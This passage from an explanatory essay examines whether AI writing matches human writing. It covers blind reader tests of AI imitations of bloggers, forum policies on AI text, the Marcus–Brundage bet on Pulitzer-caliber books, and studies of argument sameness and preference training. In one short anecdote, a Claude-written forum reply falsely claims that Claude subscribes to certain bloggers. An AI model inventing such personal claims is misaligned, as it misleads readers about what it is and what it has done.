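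Both tests get much easier for the AI as the number of genuine posts increases. Suppose the set contains one AI post and readers can't tell the posts apart. With four genuine posts, a reader who reasons carefully will give each post an 80 percent chance of being genuine, so the AI passes Test A. With only one genuine post, she will give each a 50 percent chance, so even a perfect imitation fails. The table shows the same calculation for each allowed number of genuine posts. For Test B, it assumes that each reader picks exactly one post and those who don't recognise the AI post guess at random.

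| Genuine posts shown | Test A: average rating of a perfect imitation | Test B: readers who miss a perfect imitation | Test B: most readers who can recognise the AI post if it is to pass |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50 (fails) | 50% (fails) | none |
| 2 | 67 (fails) | 67% (passes) | 10% |
| 3 | 75 (passes) | 75% (passes) | 20% |
| 4 | 80 (passes) | 80% (passes) | 25% |

These are expected results, and with 30 readers the actual result depends partly on luck. In the version of Test B with one genuine post, a perfect imitation would still have about an 18 percent chance of passing, because 18 or more of the 30 readers might guess wrong by chance.

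Test A leaves little room for error even with four genuine posts. If two of the 30 readers recognise the AI post and rate it 0, while the other 28 give it 80, the average is 74.7 and the AI fails.

But real readers may not reason so carefully. A commenter on the 2030 question worried that readers might rate all of Hanson's posts at 100 and the AI's at 80. The AI would then pass even though every reader had ranked its post last. On the Hanson market, another commenter suggested a control group who would read only genuine posts but be told that AI had written one of them. If their average rating were 70, an AI post that also got 70 would have done as well as Hanson's own posts, though it would fail Barnett's test.

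In Test C, readers saw pairs of posts, one genuine and one by AI, and tried to pick the genuine one. The AI passed if at least 60 percent of readers "cannot correctly identify" its post "in at least 30% of the pairs". This most naturally means that a reader counts as fooled if she gets at least 30 percent of the pairs wrong, even if she gets seven out of ten right. If every reader had a 70 percent chance of being right on each of ten pairs, about 62 percent would make three or more mistakes, and the AI would probably pass even though readers could usually spot it.

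The rule could also mean that, in at least 30 percent of pairs, at least 60 percent of readers must be wrong. This is much harder for the AI to pass. If 30 readers guessed at random on ten pairs, it would pass only about a quarter of the time. A forecaster could reasonably give a far higher probability under the easier interpretation.

None of the three tests measures the post's quality. The rules separately require depth and insight comparable to the blogger's, but they give no method for judging this, and Barnett kept discretion only over whether a test was fair. An AI could pass the tests by imitating one of Hanson's weaker posts. It could also fail every test with a brilliant post in its own style, because readers would see at once that Hanson hadn't written it.

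### A reader test in 2026

*Can AI Replace Me Already?* describes a similar test that the political writer Richard Hanania ran in 2026. He wrote two short opinion pieces and had Claude Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT each write a version of both. He then asked people on X and Substack which of the three versions of each piece was his.

For a piece on a Senate primary in Maine, 67 percent of 613 respondents correctly identified which of three versions was Hanania's. For a piece on housing policy, 47 percent of 592 did, while 38 percent chose Claude's version. Random guessing would have been right 33 percent of the time. If those who couldn't recognise Hanania's version guessed at random, about half the respondents recognised it in the first case and about a fifth in the second.

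The AI versions did well for unedited first attempts. Regular readers of Hanania's work were not noticeably better than others at spotting them. This matters for Barnett's tests, which required readers who knew the blogger, presumably because they would be harder to fool. Experience with AI text may help more than knowing the writer. On the Senate piece, 75 percent of respondents under 25 were right, compared with 17 percent of those aged 65 and over.

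Some respondents were also wrong about what AI can write. Claude wrote a joke comparing a politician to a "substitute math teacher having a stroke", and one respondent thought it was too funny and politically incorrect for a machine to have written.

But the test did not measure whether AI had ideas of its own, because Hanania gave the models the subject, the opinions, the comparisons and most of the arguments. The pieces were also only about 400 to 700 words long, while his best-known articles are between 5,000 and 10,000. Claude wrote a longer essay for him on the future of the Republican Party, but he did not test it on readers. The results show that AI could express his ideas in a style close to his, which is much less than nostalgebraist asked for.

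Style may also be easier to train than nostalgebraist's fourth premise suggests. When Hanania gave Claude about 500 words of an unpublished piece on the *Iliad*, it named him as the author. Developers could use such a model to score imitations automatically, as they already score answers to mathematics problems. The model might also attribute a poor imitation to him, so they would need a second score for whether the text sounded human, and neither score would reward new ideas.

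In a more ambitious experiment in August 2026, the technology newsletter Platformer had Claude imitate its columnist Casey Newton. According to Platformer's *replacing casey with claude*, Claude made about one factual error every two columns, which the writer running the experiment thought was not much worse than a person. The writer also found that Claude offered stronger opinions than before. These judgements come from one informed reader, who knew that AI had written the columns.

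Other bloggers were less impressed. Mike Masnick has AI help edit his posts and periodically checks how well it can write one, but he told readers of Techdirt (2026) that he still had no intention of letting it write for him. In November, Moffatt judged in *Is It OK to Write Blog Posts with AI Yet?* (2026) that AI writing had gone from "bloody awful" to "vaguely plausible". His first two rules for bloggers were both against letting AI write for them.

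### AI text on LessWrong

In 2025, LessWrong's moderators allowed people to post AI writing if they spent at least a minute on every 50 words, checked every claim and avoided the typical chatbot style. Since most AI text has that style, LessWrong later described the policy as a ban in practice, which moderators had enforced inconsistently on established users.

The 2026 policy requires authors to put AI text in a block that names the model. This covers anything a model wrote, even if a person then edited it, and anything a person wrote that a model substantially revised. Light editing by a model is exempt. Software scans each new post and rejects it if too much of the text outside the blocks appears to come from AI.

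The moderators' main reason is that readers treat a post as testimony. When a person writes that a result surprised her, readers learn something about her and can ask why it did. The statement means much less if a model added it. One commenter on nostalgebraist's post had Claude write a reply to it, and the reply mentioned bloggers Claude subscribed to, although Claude subscribed to none. A second moderator cared more that authors implicitly vouch that every sentence is worth the reader's time.

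Better models would weaken some of these reasons but not others. The second moderator's concern would largely go away if a model reliably wrote interesting sentences, and that moderator expected to reconsider once AI writing improved. The concern about testimony would remain, because even a brilliant AI post would not report what a person had seen or believed.

Neel Nanda, who researches the inner workings of AI models, objected that the policy seemed to cover several of his popular posts. He often dictates a rough draft, has a model turn it into prose using samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result. The moderators replied that his posts were fine, and one noted that the site's AI detector had scored all four posts he listed at 0.0. These posts are good evidence that LessWrong's readers value some writing that AI helped produce, but the ideas and most of the wording were Nanda's.

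Pangram, a commercial AI detector, correctly classified all six texts in Hanania's experiment, but nobody had edited the four AI versions. A low score on an edited post can't show how much a model contributed.

The policy also applies only to wording. If a model suggests an argument and a person writes it up in their own words, the post needs no label. An AI could therefore supply the central idea of a much-admired LessWrong post without readers learning of it.

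The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, instead uses software to scan every post and label it with the amount of AI writing, so its July 2026 policy no longer requires authors to disclose their use of AI. The forum also considers fully AI-written text "overwhelmingly likely" to be low-quality or off-topic (EA Forum, 2026). That judgment is about the posts people submit, which may be far worse than the best a model can write, since someone who lets AI write a whole post may not have spent much time on it.

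Fourteen people made forecasts on Metaculus' *When will LessWrong first curate an AI-written post*. LessWrong's moderators curate a post by selecting it for special promotion on the site. The question counts only posts that nobody had revealed to be AI-written when the moderators chose them, which makes it a kind of blind evaluation by expert readers. The median forecast was 4 September 2025, with a range from October 2024 to March 2027.

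The median date passed, and the question was still open in 2026. This is some evidence that the forecasters were too optimistic, but the event is unusually hard to observe. Someone must secretly submit an AI post, the moderators must curate it, and the author must then admit that AI wrote it. If there were a 30 percent chance that the moderators would unknowingly curate an AI post by the end of 2027, and a 20 percent chance that the author would then admit it, the chance of a known case would be only 6 percent. The 2026 policy has probably reduced that chance further, since the author would have to get the post past the detector and then admit to breaking the rules.

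## The Marcus and Brundage bet on Pulitzer-caliber books by 2027

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage publicly bet on whether AI would be able to do eight of ten intellectual tasks by the end of 2027. One task is to write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Marcus, a scientist and author, is a well-known sceptic of generative AI. Brundage, who expected rapid progress, had left OpenAI that October after six years to work independently on AI policy.

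Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out the terms. A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. In brief, the tasks are:

1. Follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
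2. Read new novels and reliably answer questions about their plots and characters.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, as good as those in the New York Times, without obvious fabrications.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who isn't an expert.
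7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction.
8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays.
9. Make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries".
10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

For the books, screenplays and discoveries, the AI must work with "little or no human involvement". Marcus had already proposed most of these tasks as tests of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly because progress in hardware is hard to predict. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

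### The arithmetic

Brundage loses the bet if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks. AI must therefore be able to write the books, write the screenplays or make the discoveries. If it can do only one of these, it must also pass all seven of the other tasks.

The stakes imply that he should be very confident. If p is the probability that he wins, he breaks even when

p × $2,000 = (1 − p) × $20,000

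which gives p = 20/22, or about 91 percent.

The confidence he needs in each of the three hardest tasks depends on how closely they are related. Assuming the other seven are certain to succeed, 55 percent each is enough if the hardest three are independent and equally likely, because the chance that all three fail is then 0.45³, or about 9 percent. If the three all succeed or fail together, he needs 91 percent for each. Books and screenplays are probably closely related, since both need a long, well-made story, while a scientific discovery could come much earlier or later.

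The other seven tasks are not certain either. If AI has an independent 95 percent chance of passing each one, its chance of passing all seven is 0.95⁷, or about 70 percent. If AI could not write the books or screenplays, Brundage's chance of winning would then be well below 91 percent, even if a Nobel-caliber discovery were guaranteed.

Brundage could therefore win without AI writing a good book. Marcus could win even if AI had written a superb novel and history, provided it still produced buggy code, failed to convert proofs and made no great discovery. Anyone interested in whether AI can write such books will need the judges' verdict on that task as well as the overall result.

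The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander thought Brundage had accepted terms too favorable to Marcus. In *Links For January 2025* (Alexander, 2025), he worried that AI might make a Nobel-quality discovery in 2026 but not quite write the Pulitzer-quality book, and that Marcus would then claim victory over the optimists. Alexander thought most people would consider such a discovery extremely fast progress. But under the rules, Marcus would win in that case only if AI also failed at least two other tasks, such as the screenplays and one more.

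### What the stakes reveal

Marcus and Brundage warned readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Someone who cared only about the money would take Marcus's side if they thought Brundage had even a 10 percent chance of losing. Marcus could therefore have accepted the odds whether he was nearly certain of winning or thought he would probably lose.

They also promised to donate their respective sums whoever wins, so the winner in effect chooses where all $22,000 goes. Compared with each man choosing where his own money goes, Brundage risks control of his $20,000 to gain control of Marcus's $2,000, so his break-even probability is still 91 percent.

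If he judged the bet only by the money, his acceptance shows that he was at least that confident. But he may also have valued the publicity or the chance to put a prediction on record. The post attributes the odds to his "strong confidence", which is better evidence than the stakes alone.

### Judging what nobody has done

The bet is about capability, so the judges may count a task that no AI has performed if they think somebody could have gotten an AI to do it by the end of 2027 at modest cost. Marcus and Brundage suggested about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. They did not want Brundage to lose merely because a task had no commercial value.

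This avoids the problem with bestseller lists, since a publisher rejecting an excellent AI novel or a studio rejecting a screenplay would not decide the bet.

The judges may have to rule on an experiment that nobody has run. The suggested computing budget for one task is about 45 times the total stakes, so no one is likely to spend it just to settle the bet. Without a trial, a judge who expects scale to solve most problems could say that a million dollars would have been enough, a sceptical judge could disagree, and neither could easily prove the other wrong.

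The ten person-weeks are also hard to reconcile with the ban on substantial human help, because a gifted editor could transform a mediocre manuscript in that time. The two rules are consistent only if people spend the weeks preparing the system and leave the creative decisions to it.

Choosing the best result is harder to classify. If a draft of a novel cost $100 to generate, $1 million would buy 10,000 drafts. One person working full time for ten weeks, or about 400 hours, could read 50 of them at eight hours each, so a model would have to reject nearly all the drafts first. If it could do that, the judgement would be largely the model's. If the organisers instead hired hundreds of readers to find one masterpiece, much of the judgement would come from people.

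One reader of Marcus and Brundage's post complained that it had no rule about repeatability and was open to cherry-picking, since a single brief without invented cases could be a fluke. That is a serious problem for the legal task, because a lawyer needs every brief to be sound. It matters less for novels, because we call a novelist great for one great book even if she threw away many bad ones.

The judges have broad discretion to deal with such problems. They can consult anyone and take months to decide. When a reader asked about films with ambiguous endings, Marcus, who is not a judge, replied that he would accept an answer that gave considerations on each side. Judges can use their discretion to make a badly worded task workable, but the result then depends partly on who they are.

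### "Caliber" as a standard

The word "caliber" lets the judges consider quality without waiting for a prize. This is especially useful for screenplays, because the judges can read the script itself, even if nobody has filmed it. The Oscars honour only filmed scripts, and voters may be responding to the actors and director.

Prizes do not mark a fixed level of quality. In 2012 the Pulitzer fiction jury nominated three finalists, but the board gave none of them the prize. A lenient judge could say that all three were of Pulitzer caliber because experts had picked them from hundreds of books, while a strict judge could say that none was. A judge would also have to decide whether an AI's book must match a typical winner or only the weakest one, which AI might do years earlier.

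Judging a scientific discovery takes time as well as expertise. Peter Higgs helped predict a new particle in 1964 and received a Nobel Prize in 2013, after physicists had found it. Johannes Fibiger received the 1926 prize in medicine for work that seemed to show that a parasitic worm caused cancer in rats, but later researchers found that he was wrong. The panel may have only months to assess a discovery from late 2027.

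Another reader suggested a blind test for books and screenplays, in which judges would sort unfamiliar texts into human and AI work. The AI would pass if they grouped its text with the award-winning human ones. This would remove prejudice against machines, but it would reward writing for seeming human rather than for deserving a prize. A better test would have judges rank unlabelled manuscripts, including recent prize finalists, by merit. Existing blind tests of fiction mostly use short texts, which can't show whether a model can sustain a whole book.

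A bet about mathematics suggests that a vague standard can still produce a clear result. In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet that AI would not produce number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, within five years. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* records that the papers had to cost no more than $100,000 each in computing. Litt had conceded by August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. His verdict is credible because he is an expert and conceding meant losing the bet. "Annals-quality" also refers to one journal in one field, where experts can check whether a proof is correct before arguing about its importance, a preliminary check that judges of a novel don't have.

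Litt's criticism also led Marcus and Brundage to soften their mathematics task, which had originally covered any proof in the literature. Their footnote now proposes 20 papers from different areas, limited to proofs that rely on theorems and definitions already in computer-checked libraries or easy to trace back to them. The AI must convert all 20. A system with a 95 percent chance of converting each paper would succeed about 36 percent of the time, and one with a 99 percent chance would succeed about 82 percent of the time.

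### Forecasts and scores since 2024

Forecasters were much less confident than Brundage. In Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning and Brundage 17 percent. At those odds, a fair stake for Brundage against Marcus's $2,000 would have been about $410. Forecasters on the site doubted that AI would do eight of the bet's tasks by the end of 2027, but they were not sceptical about every task. They gave AI a 99 percent chance of reliably answering questions about a novel before 2030, and a 90 percent chance of converting arbitrary proofs by then.

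The day after the bet, Marcus also predicted in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. He listed this prediction under "high confidence" and said he would not be shocked if AI reliably solved none of the tasks.

He was right. Marcus scored the prediction as correct in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026* and suggested that AI might not have solved any of the tasks. Taylor also scored it as correct, but thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task. The result was not certain in advance, as traders on a related question in Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* had put the chance of any AI solving more than four tasks in 2025 at 28 percent. However, the prediction would have been correct whether AI had solved zero tasks or four, and those scores would have very different implications for 2027.

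Marcus had hardly changed his count by September 2026, when he wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He complained that machines still made things up and said only people could write Pulitzer-worthy novels, but he did not go through the tasks one by one. In December he told a conference in Dubai that AGI would not arrive in 2027 and that current systems lacked reliability and deep understanding, according to Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish-language report *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*.

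Taylor quotes Brundage's 2025 forecast of "something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects by end of 2027". Such a system would probably be enough to win the bet, though "most respects" might not include literature.

Other optimists did not treat success on individual tasks as nearly certain. Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, expected AI to surpass almost all human intellectual labour within a few years, but they gave it an 85 percent chance of completing the legal-brief task by the end of 2027. They also gave a 70 percent chance that by early 2028 AI could write a full film script comparable to that of a big-budget studio film, a much lower standard than an Oscar.

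### Each side's best case in December 2026

Marcus can argue that the supposedly easier tasks demand reliability. An obituary with one invented award fails, as does a program with one serious bug. Claude's imitations of Platformer's columnist contained about one factual error for every two columns. If AI had an 85 percent chance of passing each of the seven easier tasks, the chance Ren and Khoja gave it on the legal brief, and the results were independent, it would have only a 32 percent chance of passing all seven. Marcus can add that no book written entirely by AI seems to have won the kind of critical respect that a Pulitzer finalist gets.

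Brundage's best reply is that everyday chatbots are a poor guide to what a well-funded attempt could do. A team with $1 million of computing could have a system check every fact in an obituary against its source, look up every case in a legal brief, and test a program for weeks. Failures on different tasks would also be related, so a general improvement in reliability could fix several at once, which means the 32 percent figure is probably too low.

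Brundage also has a good claim to the discovery task after AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* that this had spooked many people in the industry. Marcus could object that there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, that proving what most mathematicians already believed does not shift a paradigm, or that people were too involved. A judge with broad discretion could still reasonably decide that solving one of the most famous problems in mathematics is a Nobel-caliber achievement.

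If the panel accepted that, Brundage could lose both the books and the screenplays and still win, so the 17 percent chance that forecasters gave him looks too low. But he would need to win all seven of the other tasks with about a year left, so 91 percent still looks much too high.

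## Experiments that compare AI and human writing

Since 2025, several groups of researchers have run blind evaluations of short passages by people and AI models to test how well the models write. Other researchers compared the arguments in thousands of essays, which is closer to judging what an audience would have to admire in a talk.

### Trained writers against AI models

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 admired authors such as Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. For each author, the writers received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style, and a detailed account of what should happen in the new passage, based on a real passage by that author. They could write up to 450 words, had no time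 limit, and earned $75 per excerpt. Three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions.

Judges then compared pairs of excerpts, one by a person and one by AI, without knowing which was which. The judges were the 28 writers, who served as experts but never judged their own work, and 516 general readers with college degrees. In one task, judges chose the better-written excerpt. In the other, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt that better captured its style.

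For a second round, the researchers gave a separate copy of GPT-4o extra training, called fine-tuning, on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained the copy to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. They left out the passages that the writers had been asked to imitate.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, all of which the table converts to percentages. When experts judged the style of the fine-tuned models, they chose the AI excerpt about 74 percent of the time, or nearly three to one. The reported odds ratio is 8.16, which is easy to misread as a preference of eight to one. It is the AI excerpt's odds of winning (0.74/0.26, or about 2.85) divided by the human excerpt's odds (0.26/0.74, or about 0.35), which equals the square of the AI excerpt's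 odds.

| How often judges chose the AI excerpt (odds ratio) | Experts | General readers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompted models, style | 29% (0.16) | 51% (1.06) |
| Prompted models, writing quality | 27% (0.13) | 57% (1.82) |
| Fine-tuned models, style | 74% (8.16) | 80% (16.65) |
| Fine-tuned models, writing quality | 58% (1.87) | 70% (5.42) |

The experts clearly disliked the prompted models' writing, while general readers slightly preferred it to the human writing. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI writing, though the experts' preference on quality was modest, with a margin of error from about 52 to 63 percent. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports larger figures for the experts: 82.7 percent preferred human writing at first, and 62 percent preferred AI writing after fine-tuning. The paper may have counted each pair once instead of counting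 every judgement.

Fine-tuning seems to have helped by removing chatbot mannerisms. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Experts were less likely to choose prompted excerpts with higher detector scores, while general readers' choices varied little with the scores. Clichés accounted for about 16 percent of the effect among experts.

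To explain their choices, general readers often said that an excerpt flowed well or was easier to follow, while experts discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. General readers also barely agreed with one another about the quality of the prompted excerpts. Their agreement was 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the experts, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With thousands of judgements, an average preference can be statistically clear even when it is almost no help in predicting what the next reader will like.

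The experiment put the human writers at a disadvantage. Imitating Rushdie for $75 is not what a novelist does best, whereas the fine-tuned model had trained on nearly everything he had published. The second round also included only 30 AI excerpts, one for each author. But the models date from 2024, so the prompted results probably understate what current models can do.

### Tests with larger audiences

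In March 2026, the New York Times published a quiz in which readers chose between human and AI passages. More than 86,000 people took part and 54 percent preferred the AI text, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) quotes the newspaper as saying that it had AI choose a strong piece of existing writing and then write its own version. The blogger complained that some of the human passages were not especially good, and that readers of modern American poetry would probably recognise one of them. Both complaints are serious, because the AI chose the human passages its own writing was compared with, and anyone who recognised a passage was no longer judging blind.

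The passages were also short. FlowingData (2026) pointed out that they did not require sustained coherence and that longer ones would probably favour human writers. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence ran his own test in 2025 with three other novelists, including Robin Hobb. The four had sold about 15 million books between them. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that readers of eight stories, each about 350 words long, preferred the AI ones and could not reliably tell which they were. But Lawrence (2025) expected human writers to win every time if the stories were 20,000-word novellas. He could not test this because he could not persuade busy authors to write the novellas or enough volunteers to read them.

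Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University ran a better-controlled experiment, published in 2026 as *Bot or not*. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The researchers told each participant that the author was a person or an AI, but sometimes this was false. This let them measure the effect of the stated author separately from the effect of the story itself.

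Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that participants rated the AI stories about 6 percent higher than the human ones for quality and 8 percent higher for engagement. They also rated any story higher if they thought a person had written it. In two further studies, participants read one story of each kind and tried to identify the author, but did no better than chance. People who said they knew a lot about AI did somewhat better, while those who said they knew a lot about fiction did not. The finding about fiction knowledge fits Hanania's test, where his regular readers had no advantage in spotting his work.

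The main weakness is that the experiment used only six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT. With more than 1,600 readers, Sears and Weisberg could measure opinions of these stories precisely, but three stories are a small sample of what people or ChatGPT can write. If one of the human authors wrote a worse story than usual, recruiting more readers would not correct for it.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a blind test in which human judges rated stories on 11 aspects of quality. Their ratings of AI and human stories did not differ significantly on nine aspects, and they rated the AI stories higher on the other two, elaboration and authenticity. An AI judge, also blind to who wrote each story, strongly favoured the AI stories. Anyone who replaces human judges with a model to save money could therefore conclude that AI writes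 much better than people, even where human readers see little difference.

### What an AI label does to ratings

Justin Berg, Manav Raj and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments in which they gave a total of 27,491 participants creative writing by ChatGPT and varied what they said about its author. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* reports that ratings fell by an average of 6.2 percent when people learned of AI's involvement. The researchers tried changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human, and describing the text as a collaboration, but none of these reliably reduced the drop.

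Their paper, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, attributes the drop to readers finding the work less authentic. But in the blind test, readers preferred the AI stories on two of the 11 aspects, one of which was authenticity. So readers seem to judge authenticity partly by who they believe wrote the text.

*Know Your Author* (2026) found no statistically significant penalty for the AI label, but this gives little reason to doubt the penalty found in the larger study. The average rating was 4.72 for stories labelled human and 4.52 for the same stories labelled AI. That difference of about 4 percent is close to the larger study's. The experiment had only about 250 participants in three groups, and their ratings varied so much that it would have detected a true penalty of 6 percent only about a quarter of the time.

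AI judges also favour writing that is labelled as human. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals (2025) gave 556 people and 13 AI models passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and GPT-4's versions of them, with correct labels, swapped labels or none. The models favoured passages with a human label more strongly than the people did. In a second study, 14 models judged one another's work, and a human label raised a text's chance of being preferred by about 26 percentage points. An AI judge can thus favour AI writing when it is unlabelled but mark it down when it is labelled as AI.

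A 6 percent penalty is small enough for good writing to overcome. It is about as large as the quality advantage of the AI stories in the Villanova experiment, although the two studies used different texts and scales. But researchers paid most of these participants to read to the end, whereas people on a forum can close an AI post after one sentence. The audience for a talk is more like the paid participants, because people who are already seated will usually listen. An honest label might therefore harm an AI talk less than an AI blog post.

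### Argument collapse

None of these experiments tested whether the AI's writing contained new ideas. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Argument Collapse*, which studied what essays argue. They collected 1,039 responses people had written for 195 New York Times debates, and 448 longer responses from 61 forums in the magazine Boston Review. They then had five AI models (GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax) answer the same questions, producing 23,381 essays.

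Because there were so many essays, the researchers used another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, to compare them. The model first extracted each essay's main argument (the overall claim the essay defends) and its supporting points. One researcher checked 30 human essays and found that the model had extracted all 30 main arguments correctly. The model then compared every pair of main arguments from the same debate and labelled each pair equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. The first two labels counted as a match. Two researchers labelled 100 pairs by hand, and the model's labels agreed with each researcher's 93 percent of the time on whether a pair matched.

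An argument counted as unique if it matched no other in its group. Since large groups offer more chances of a match, Kim and colleagues calculated how often arguments would be unique if they drew the same number from each group. For an argument with d matches in a group of n, the chance of finding no match in a sample of m is

C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose that two of nine writers make the same argument and the other seven all make different ones. In a sample of five, each of the two has a chance of 35/70, or 50 percent, of appearing unique. The other seven are always unique, so the group scores (7 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 9, or 89 percent. If five models all make the same argument, they score zero.

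In the New York Times debates, 65.3 percent of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 percent of the AI ones. In Boston Review, the figures were 78.6 and 18.4 percent. One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models generated arguments for keeping up essential hygiene but giving up the neurotic pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers said much the same. Others wrote about religious purification, cultural differences, or the futility of trying to control life in the suburbs.

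The models' supporting points were also more alike. Among essays with the same main argument, 41.0 percent of the human points were unique, but only 9.1 percent of the AI points were. People tended to cite a particular case, such as the poor flood protection that Hurricane Sandy exposed, while the models more often used abstract concepts and phrases such as "research indicates". On questions with two clear sides, 76.1 percent of the human essays took a strong position, compared with 63.4 percent of the AI essays.

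The 3.4 percent figure from the New York Times comparison is a good measure of how similar the models' typical answers are, but it doesn't show how often a model writes something unusual. The researchers generated several essays with each model and then chose one representative argument for it. Suppose each of the five models makes the same popular argument 60 percent of the time, and otherwise makes an argument that appears in no other essay. If the representative is the model's most common argument, all five will match and none will be unique. But if we picked one essay at random from each model, about 42 percent of their arguments would be unique.

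The human essays were not a random sample either. The New York Times had invited the contributors, and editors planning a debate look for people who will disagree. Five columnists who each chose to write about cleanliness might have repeated one another more. Memorization is a less likely explanation for the gap, even though the models had probably seen some of the older debates in training. The gap also appeared in six recent Boston Review forums, where 84.0 percent of the human arguments and 35.6 percent of the AI arguments were unique. Most of those forums were published after the training data of three of the models ended.

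A uniqueness score also doesn't measure whether an argument is new to the world. An argument can be unique among nine essays and still be centuries old, like the student's theory of free will.

*Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026) found similar convergence in much simpler work. Wenger and Kenett gave people and AI models three standard creativity tests. Such tests might ask for unusual uses of an everyday object. *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (Dolan, 2026) explains that the models could match or exceed people on individual tasks, but their answers resembled one another much more than people's answers did. Someone who read one model's answers might be impressed, and would notice the similarity only after reading the other models' answers.

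### Preference training as a cause

Many researchers blame this sameness, and the dullness of much AI prose, on preference training. Before this training, a base model can write in almost any manner found in its training data. Developers then collect pairs of answers and ask people which they prefer. They use these choices to train a reward model, a second system that predicts how much people will like an answer. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, while keeping it fairly close to its starting behaviour. In the standard version of this method, the ideal result is

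new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is larger when the developers hold the model closer to its starting behaviour.

Suppose that raters slightly prefer whatever sounds familiar. If the reward includes a bonus of α times the logarithm of the old probability, the new probability is proportional to the old one raised to the power 1 + α/β. For example, a base model might make four equally good arguments 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the time. If α is twice β, cubing these numbers and rescaling them to total 100 percent gives 64, 27, 8 and 1 percent. Through this process, called mode collapse, the rarest argument almost disappears, although nobody thought it was worse.

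The same thing can happen without any preference for the familiar, because raters disagree. If 55 percent of them prefer a safe essay and 45 percent prefer a bold one, a model trained hard enough to win comparisons will write the safe essay nearly every time. Nathan Lambert, who has trained open language models, made the related argument in his 2025 essay *Why AI writing is mid* that combining many people's preferences suppresses the quirks that give a writer a voice.

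The writer Gwern Branwen noticed early on that ChatGPT kept producing rhyming poems even when he asked for unrhymed verse. The base version of GPT-3 had been able to write unrhymed verse. Rhyme is a safe choice if most raters think poems should rhyme.

Kim and colleagues tested part of this explanation by giving pairs of essays to six automatic evaluators, including two reward models trained on human preferences. All six tended to favour essays whose argument other writers had also made. When humans wrote both essays, the two reward models did so in 75 and 67 percent of the debates. When a human and an AI essay made the same argument, both reward models favoured the AI essay in every debate. An evaluator built for creative writing had no clear preference in that comparison, so the bias isn't inevitable.

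But the common arguments may simply have been better, since people often make the same argument because it is strong. *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing* (2026) reports a strong negative correlation (−0.67) between an essay's quality and the rarity of its claims, and suggests that a coherent case is easier to build from widely accepted claims. The AI essays had almost perfect quality scores, but their claims were about a fifth as rare as those in people's essays. A reward model that scores well-organised essays highly could therefore push a model towards common arguments even if no rater cared how common they were.

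*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes a more direct test. Models at different stages of training wrote very short stories, for example about the last phone call ever made, and models from the same stages then judged pairs of stories. Training beyond the base model made the stories more predictable, as the theory implies, but hardly increased the models' preference for predictable stories when they acted as judges. The experiment used only ten prompts, and none of the stories was longer than about 170 words.

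Preference training is also unlikely to be the only cause. Competing laboratories train their models on much of the same internet text, so their base models may already favour the same arguments. And a model given only a question lacks the profession, home town and grievances that the columnists could draw on when they answered it.

### Attempts to get more variety

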